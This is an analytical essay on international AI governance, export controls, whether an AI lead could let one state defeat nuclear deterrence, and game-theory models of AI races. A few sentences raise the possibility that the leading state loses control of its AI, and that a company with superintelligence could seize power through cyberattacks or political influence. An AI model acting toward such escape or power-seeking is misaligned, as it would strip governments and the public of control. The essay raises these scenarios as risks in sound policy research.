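Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

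The four leading developers below made different choices about these two documents and the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Company | EU code of practice | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
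| Meta | Refused in 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |

All four signed the document that their own president presented to them. Google also signed the European code, which is backed by law, unlike the Paris Call, which Google did not sign. Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the AI Act in Europe and must prove its compliance some other way.

British prime minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a larger group made up of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A G20 agreement would include the United States and China, which are missing from the Paris Call. But the G20 works by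 consensus, so either country could weaken the text or block it.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global AI framework within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Trump publicly opposes international supervision, so the UN has little chance of getting the United States, the leading AI power, to accept such a framework by then.

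### China's world AI organisation

China has been much more willing than the United States to endorse global AI plans. It announced an AI governance initiative in 2023, a plan to help developing countries build AI skills in 2024, and a governance action plan in 2025. That year it also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

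The organisation's members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that the founding agreement commits the organisation to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Guterres attended and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The agreement's aims are too general for a developer in Kazakhstan to know from them what to do differently.

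China's domestic rules are more specific, covering what data developers may use for training, what a model may produce and how companies must register it before release. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) points out that Chinese officials treat safety largely as regime security. For example, a benchmark from a government think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics". ChinaTechNews finds that Chinese regulation concentrates on harm to consumers, children and businesses, and does too little about the dangers of the most advanced systems.

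Wong and Fedasiuk worry that cheap open-weight models could spread Chinese standards even if diplomacy fails. Users abroad do get whatever political biases an open model learned in training, but they can change them, and the model's maker can't enforce its preferences there. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about topics censored in China.

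### Is the leader setting the terms?

Supporters of the winner-take-all claim can point to the chip rules as proof that American dominance already works. A company in Malaysia has to turn away Chinese customers or ask Washington for permission, and Gulf companies have given up Chinese suppliers. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that a country that builds its hospitals and power grids on American AI adopts American standards for privacy, security and accountability "by default".

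The evidence about chips is strong, but the argument about hospitals isn't. French hospitals have used Microsoft software for decades and still follow European privacy law. American technology can make some choices easier than others, and an American court or agency can have jurisdiction over the supplier. But the buyer's own parliament can require local data storage or independent tests, and a supplier that wants the contract usually has to agree.

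Others think the United States is giving up its chance to write the rules. "We’ve completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China," an unnamed American scholar told the reporter at the Shanghai conference. In this view, the United States has the best models and most of the computing power, but the EU writes the laws, China founds the organisations, and France and Britain draft the declarations.

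That view overstates China's influence. Wong and Fedasiuk, who want the United States to take part in international talks, accept that China's involvement may have been "more performative than substantive". No leading American developer has changed a model to satisfy the Shanghai organisation. The EU has had more influence, because its rules have already made companies abroad document and test their models.

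The two readings mostly describe different kinds of rule. The US government has power where it can refuse to supply something, and for now it is not interested in a global safety law. It might well get one if it tried, since most leading developers are American and many governments already want an agreement. Its lead is therefore a source of power even when it chooses not to use it. But the EU's experience suggests that this opportunity may shrink, because companies that have built their procedures around one law will resist switching to another.

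### Countries that depend on both powers

Countries that buy from both the United States and China can offend one by obeying the other. In May 2025, American officials warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. China responded that anyone who helped enforce the warning might break Chinese law. That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the statement a day later.

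Indonesia became a founding member of the Shanghai organisation in July 2026 and appeared on the American licence list in November. The official reason for the listing was the risk of smuggling, and the list also includes friendlier countries such as Singapore, which has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. Joining an American group evidently doesn't guarantee easier access to chips, even though, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the State Department launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies.

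The exemption for American companies may deepen the five listed countries' dependence. An Indonesian company that wants its own advanced chips needs a licence, while an American cloud company can install the same chips in Jakarta and rent them out. Renting is then the easiest legal option, but it leaves the American company in control of the hardware.

Some countries are looking for ways to depend less on American technology. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that India is hedging because American export policy is unpredictable. Another analysis in the journal calls the breadth of an American export-control order on Anthropic's models "unprecedented". A government that buys access to a closed American model therefore has to consider the US government's future decisions as well as the developer's.

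*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments control it. This is most true of chips, because the alternatives to American ones are poor. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that China wanted most of them for itself. Qatar alone is now allowed to import more than that from the United States.

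Countries have far more choice in models and law. An Indonesian hospital can run a Chinese open-weight model on servers rented from an American company, and it must handle patients' data under an Indonesian privacy law that draws heavily on the EU's.

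## Could AI give one state military dominance over all others?

A country that could defeat every rival with few losses wouldn't need a large market or votes on standards committees, because it could force others to follow its rules. Some influential people in AI think the technology may give this power to the leading country in AI. If they are right, the winner-take-all claim holds however weak the economic arguments for it are. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt that AI will do this, because even a poor country is too dangerous to conquer if some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

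### The argument for dominance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. This requires much more than having the strongest armed forces. The United States spends far more on its military than any other country, but it has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain military dominance over all others. The argument is that once AI does most of the work of AI research, a small lead grows quickly. Suppose one country reaches this point six months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast as before. By the time the rival gets there, the leader has made five years' worth of progress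 at the old speed.

The leader then sets its AI systems to work on weapons, such as drone swarms, cyberattacks and missile defences, and on the factories that make them. Finally, it makes its lead permanent by using its new forces, or just the threat of them, to stop every other country's AI programme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bold version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that a lead of only months could matter enormously, and that the resulting military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Robot factories, for example, might build thousands of interceptors for each of a rival's missiles. He cited the 1991 Gulf War as one historical example, in which an American-led coalition with more advanced weapons defeated Iraq's large army in six weeks. Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner wanted the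 United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race. China would get non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for limits on the spread of superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more cautious than Aschenbrenner in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He hoped a coalition of democracies could turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one, but presented this only as a possibility. He wrote mostly about making democracies too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage, whereas Aschenbrenner expected rival armed forces to be hopelessly outclassed within years.

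By January 2026 Amodei was putting more emphasis on the danger. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He also thought nuclear deterrence might not hold against such an AI, which brought him closer to Aschenbrenner's view.

### How big would the lead have to be?

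These arguments are usually about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether reaching AGI first would be enough for military dominance. They imagine numbered levels of AI ability, where a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have little advantage over one at level 29.

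Until 2025, the American lead over China in AI averaged seven months. If military dominance took ten years' worth of extra progress, a country with that lead would have to do research about 17 times as fast as before to achieve dominance within those seven months.

Rivals could also cut the lead short. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state that fears defeat to steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. Security experts rate how well an organisation can resist such attacks on a five-level scale, and they generally put AI companies at level two or three. Resisting a top-priority operation by a powerful state requires level five.

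If AI progress accelerated fast enough, in what is often called an intelligence explosion, rivals might have no time to respond. But the leading state would also have less time to make sure that its AI did what the state wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the leader lost control of the AI, no state would have a decisive strategic advantage. This makes it less likely that one country will dominate the world, but the other countries could lose their independence to the AI instead.

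Even an AI that obeys its makers might not serve their government, because private companies build the leading models. Segal warns that a company with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power for itself.

AI's military effects could also come slowly and without any single decisive weapon, as Ding and Dafoe expect of general-purpose technologies. Electricity is an example. Armies used the telegraph in the 1850s and navies had electric searchlights by the 1880s, but radar became important only in the Second World War. By then all the major powers had electricity, so any advantage depended on how well each used it.

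People who run armed forces tend to agree that adopting AI is the hard part. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for OpenAI's *AI and International Security*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that a military unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

Defenders of the dominance argument can reply that AI will itself put new technology to military use, by designing the weapons, running the factories and flying the drones. That would remove some of the delay that Ding and Dafoe describe, but building factories and testing weapons would still take time, and robots have improved more slowly than chatbots.

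### What defeating a nuclear deterrent would require

North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output, but they can't safely invade it or force it to disarm. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI is unlikely to change this. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

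This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, described three ways to defeat it in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. An attacker could destroy all the defender's weapons at once, stop the order to fire them from getting through, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

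Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mainly listen for them. But submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But the attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could also jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines from underwater loudspeakers. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cited, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

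Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to this search, because governments already have more satellite images than their analysts can study. Finding a truck's approximate position might be enough, since the attacker could then bomb the whole area. But the countermeasures are cheap, and a country can use them without advanced AI. Lalwani mentioned work by Thomas MacDonald on simple defences such as netting over roads and dummy launchers.

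A missile defence would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Land-based missiles travel between the United States and Russia or China in about half an hour, at about 20 times the speed of sound, and can release decoys along with their warheads. Winter-Levy said that the United States was considering a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, and Fearon notes that a state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance.

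AI may help an attacker most by cutting off the order to fire, because it is already good at hacking. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and a disabled network can recover. Retaliation may not need an order from a living leader. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister to open if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically.

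### How sure would an attacker have to be?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a nuclear first strike as worthwhile only if its expected gain, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, is positive. Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's ability to retaliate, *V* is the value of success, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* is a fixed loss from attacking, whatever the outcome.

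If retaliation would do 100 units of damage and the fixed cost is 1, the results are:

| Chance of success | Success must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 2.0 |

At a 90 per cent chance of success, success has to be worth about an eighth as much as avoiding nuclear retaliation to justify the attack. Few political goals are that valuable. The attacker must also know its actual chance of success, but nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on every Russian submarine and missile truck. If AI estimates the chance at 99 per cent and it is really 90, the attacker has underestimated how much success must be worth by a factor of six.

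The paper treats the AGI race differently because it assumes that the winner would dominate completely and the loser couldn't retaliate. The main objection to this assumption is that a country could lose the race and still have working submarines from which to launch nuclear weapons.

Some military planners would accept less than total success. Winter-Levy described a long dispute between academics, most of whom think losing even a few cities would make victory meaningless, and American officials, who have wanted to limit the damage from a nuclear war. If AI could reduce the expected loss from 20 cities to two, an American threat to escalate might become more believable, even though a first strike would still be a disaster.

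### Could cheap weapons or fast research overcome these obstacles?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has survived mainly because defeating it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for a country with a large lead. That country could then afford radar satellites to look for submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

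The numbers in the article don't support such a strong conclusion. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. In Pimpale's example of a winning defence, interceptors cost $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving.

The evidence on costs also suggests a saving of less than tenfold. At two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and administration make up about half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and manufacturing costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing, which includes materials and physical work as well as engineering. A rival with slightly older AI could also reduce its costs.

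Speed is a more serious threat to deterrence than cost. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI creates a military advantage with how fast rivals can respond. During parts of the Cold War, for instance, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted.

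Faster research could open a much wider gap. Pruet and colleagues imagine, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that AI makes research on underwater detection ten times as fast by 2030. The following decade would bring a century's worth of progress, and the submarines the United States is now building could be obsolete before the last one entered service.

Rivals would notice a huge network of new satellites and have time to respond. But they might not notice if AI suddenly made the United States much better at analysing the data it already had. Such a short, hidden opportunity is the most plausible way for AI to make a first strike tempting.

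Fearon prefers to ask what a superintelligence couldn't do, since he thinks nobody can usefully define something beyond human imagination. His examples are breaking the laws of physics and predicting the coin toss a general uses to choose where to attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to put the chance of such disarmament at zero, but it doesn't show how high the chance is.

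Countries worried about losing their weapons in a first strike could also preserve deterrence by building more of them, driving their launchers faster or letting junior officers order a launch. Each of these measures makes a first strike harder to carry out but also makes an accident more likely.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of an AGI race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If it doesn't, they see grave danger whichever country wins.

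### Countries without nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence protects some countries better than others. Only nine have nuclear weapons, and the rest must rely on their conventional forces or on allies that might not risk their own cities to defend them. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A country with a long lead in military AI might therefore be able to defeat most of the world's armed forces but still have to bargain with Russia and China.

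A state that can defeat another country's army may still be unable to govern that country. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. AI might make occupation easier by automating surveillance and policing. But threatened countries would have a strong reason to get their own nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector, which would reduce the number of countries the leading state could safely attack.

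### What could a seven-month lead do?

AI hacking is a recent example of a sudden lead in a militarily useful skill. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

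A model can be seven months ahead of trend without being that far ahead of its competitors. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month, and once the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up in November, any government with enough chips could run a model this capable itself.

A military with sole use of a model like this for seven months could steal plans, break into networks and leave hidden malware for a future war. Pimpale thinks AI hacking could confuse or delay a rival's early-warning systems, though probably not take them over. That might matter in the first days of a war over Taiwan. But an attacker loses its access when the victim finds and fixes the flaw it used, and defenders can use AI to look for flaws too. Fearon adds that fear of hidden malware could discourage both sides from attacking, because neither could be sure its own weapons would work.

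Seven months is too short to build most of what a disarming strike would need. The United States doesn't plan to launch the first satellite in its new radar network until 2028, and missile defences take years to develop. An attack on command systems would help only if the attacker was also ready to destroy the submarines, trucks and silos before those systems recovered.

The same seven-month lead would matter more if AI greatly accelerated research, as it has begun to do at OpenAI. At ten times the old speed, seven months would bring almost six years of progress. A military would still have to turn the new designs into working weapons. Even during its four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb, the United States couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union. A lead of almost six years could decide a conventional war, but the obstacles to disarming a nuclear power would remain.

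### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals wouldn't let any country get so far ahead. If one state tried to build superintelligence, others would sabotage the project in secret, then launch open cyberattacks on it, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

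The threat works only if leaders agree about when to carry it out. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but a data centre training a superintelligence may look like one training a better chatbot. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, starts with the premise that China would expect to lose its government or its great-power status if only the United States had superintelligence. A Chinese leader who doubted this would have little reason to risk a war.

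The pace of AI progress creates another difficulty for MAIM. Pruet and colleagues reason that if AI improves gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves abruptly, that country has a strong reason to attack, but it may have only weeks to recognise the danger and act. MAIM is therefore most likely to work when the danger is great and visible well in advance.

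Sabotage might also fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries with strong hackers, and AI could make the best-protected projects even harder to disrupt. If sabotage failed, missiles would be the only option left. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They add that leaders might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion happening, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

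Destroying a data centre wouldn't destroy what its researchers had learned. As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of AI takes less computing power, so a state could train a dangerous model in more places and hide the work more easily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could delay superintelligence, perhaps long enough for useful safety research, but not prevent it permanently.

The threat of sabotage also depends on how much states trust their nuclear weapons. A government that trusts its nuclear-armed submarines can let a rival pull ahead in AI and still expect to survive. If it thinks AI will soon make those submarines useless, it has a much stronger reason to bomb the rival's data centres, and its leaders may feel they have little to lose by starting a nuclear war.

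## If there can be only one winner, should a state race?

In the strongest version of the winner-take-all claim, the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI will dominate all the others. Even if that is true, racing isn't necessarily a country's best choice, because hurrying can cause an accident that harms everyone, including the winner, and can make rivals hurry too. Researchers have used game theory to work out when these dangers outweigh the prize.

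Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one whose main aim in AI policy is to reach powerful AI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Under this definition, a state can develop AI quickly and improve it every year without racing.

### Why rivals cut safety

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that hits everyone.

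A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, which is the winner-take-all case. When *e* = 0.5, the loser gets half as much as the winner, perhaps because it can buy the medicines that the winner's AI discovers.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2. At *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, leaving it about a 20 per cent chance of success. The follower gets the same value from letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2), so it has no reason to try.

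At *e* = 1, losing is worth nothing, so the follower will cut its safety as far as it must to win. To stay ahead, the leader must cut its own safety to 0.2, where the follower can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The bigger prize raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent.

The formulas also give the average risk across all possible capabilities. These are the results for two teams whose capabilities lie between 0 and 1.5:

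| What the teams know | Winner takes all (*e* = 1) | Loser gets half (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 30% |

A smaller prize makes the race safer in every row of the table. Knowing how capable the teams are makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and two teams that know they are close lead each other to cut safety. More competitors can also increase the danger. With five teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, the winner-take-all risk is 70 per cent instead of 25.

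In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning, and they found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Most races are safer when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. In a very decisive race, publishing capabilities increases the danger. Public benchmarks that put American and Chinese models a few months apart could therefore make an ordinary race safer but a winner-take-all race more dangerous.

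These results show that a race is dangerous, but they don't give any single state a reason to hold back. Cutting safety is each team's best response to the others, even though all would be safer if they agreed not to.

### When pausing is in a state's own interest

For Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is never worse than the worst way of losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped that restriction. They imagine two countries that could build superintelligence, each of which must either race or pause. The result depends on four quantities:

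- The capability gap (Δ) is how far one country is ahead in computing power, research and other resources. At 0 the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means winner-take-all. A country that loses safely gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of losing control (*C*) is the harm each country suffers from an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
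- Technological uncertainty (σ) represents doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas, a higher σ means that luck matters more and capability less.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins and none if a pausing country wins. They based the 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes about as bad as human extinction. The figure is a judgement, and typical estimates for extinction alone are around 5 per cent.

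If two evenly matched countries both pause, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82 per cent, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is below 0.5 when *C* is more than about 1.6, in which case a country that expects its rival to pause should pause too.

Pausing is much harder to justify if the rival races. A country that joins the race has an even chance of winning and faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it pauses, its chance of winning drops to 18 per cent, but the risk of catastrophe falls only to about 12 per cent, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing is then worthwhile only if *C* is above 8.9.

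Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes. The examples all assume *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Outcome | What the countries do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Level countries, *C* = 1 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | Level countries, *C* = 3 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Level countries, *C* = 10 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | A gap of 0.2, *C* = 2 |

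In the Subversion example, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and a 62 per cent chance if it pauses while the follower races. It can therefore be careful and still be more likely to win. The follower triples its chance of winning, from 12 to 38 per cent, by taking the risk of racing while the leader pauses.

The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to the same danger from countries that are behind. Under the model's payoffs, if players must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe development is the only stable outcome until the chance of disaster reaches about 52 per cent. Safe development is the only stable outcome above 92 per cent, and either can be stable between those thresholds. The thresholds are high partly because a lone unsafe player who gets lucky earns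 about twice as much as each player would if both were safe.

### Which assumptions matter most

Lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 makes pausing easier to justify in Roussel and colleagues' model, but doubling σ has an even larger effect. These are the lowest values of *C* at which one of two level countries should pause:

| Assumptions | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
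| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

A bigger prize therefore favours racing. But even when the winner takes everything, a state should pause if it thinks losing control would be bad enough. The winner-take-all claim concerns only *W*, and a government also needs views on *C* and σ to decide. Nobody has measured σ for superintelligence, and a small change in it can reverse the advice.

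The answer also depends on the assumed risk. If racing brought a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 15, a country whose rival paused should pause too only if *C* were above 2.9. The model may also make pausing look too attractive, because in it, if both countries pause, one still wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. A real pause could leave some danger, or delay the benefits for decades.

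Governments act on what they believe *C* to be, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of it are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. Much of their evidence about governments comes from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made dominance its goal. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter.

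Their countries choose only once, whereas real developers can change speed at any time. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this as a game in which two companies continually choose how fast to go. If they are level and only a little beyond what is safe, both pause. If they are level and far beyond it, both race, presumably because safety research would take too long to catch up. At intermediate danger, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

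### Do the payoffs really favour racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of what supporters of racing believe and still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They start with payoffs that favour racing, then revise them in three steps. They intend the payoff numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
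| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Racing gives a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races.

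Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because hurrying increases several independent risks, such as losing control of AI, misuse and preventive war. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful if the race keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails. These are good reasons to dislike a race, but they don't change either side's best choice, because 1 is still better than 0.

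The value of racing alone then falls from 4 to 3 because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. Racing and holding back are now equally good if the rival holds back, but racing is still better if the rival races. Since racing is never worse, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race, so the first two revisions don't establish the conclusion.

In their final revision, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because countries that cooperate could share safety research, agree on tests and reduce the risk of war. The result is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It has the same structure as the Trust outcome. If the numbers were exact, a state should hold back whenever it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would too.

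The case against racing therefore depends on whether cooperation can work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the superpowers cooperated during the Cold War, but they don't estimate how likely an AI agreement is. They also note that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. That might justify holding back alone, but only if it greatly reduced the danger. In the example with two evenly matched countries, holding back alone reduced the chance of catastrophe by less than three percentage points.

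### Does believing in a race create one?

In a stag hunt, a change of belief can start a race even if the technology hasn't changed. A state that thinks there is a 50 per cent chance its rival will hold back should hold back too. If the rival's leaders then announce that the winner will rule the world, the state might lower its estimate to 20 per cent and start racing, which the rival would see as proof that it had been right.

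In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning that talking about an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argued that describing AI competition as an arms race misjudged the danger and created new risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that by racing, a state may convince its opponent that restraint was never possible.

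The Manhattan Project shows how fear of a rival can drive a dangerous programme. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Germany turned out not to be close, and Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Albert Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known. The American bomb then helped start a real race with the Soviet Union.

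Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain from a rivalry exaggerated foreign threats. OpenAI warned the US government in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A company can benefit from giving a warning that is true, so the claim needs checking against what China does.

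Race talk can also weaken regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that without it America would lose to China. But the argument doesn't always succeed. The ban never became law, and several states have since regulated leading developers.

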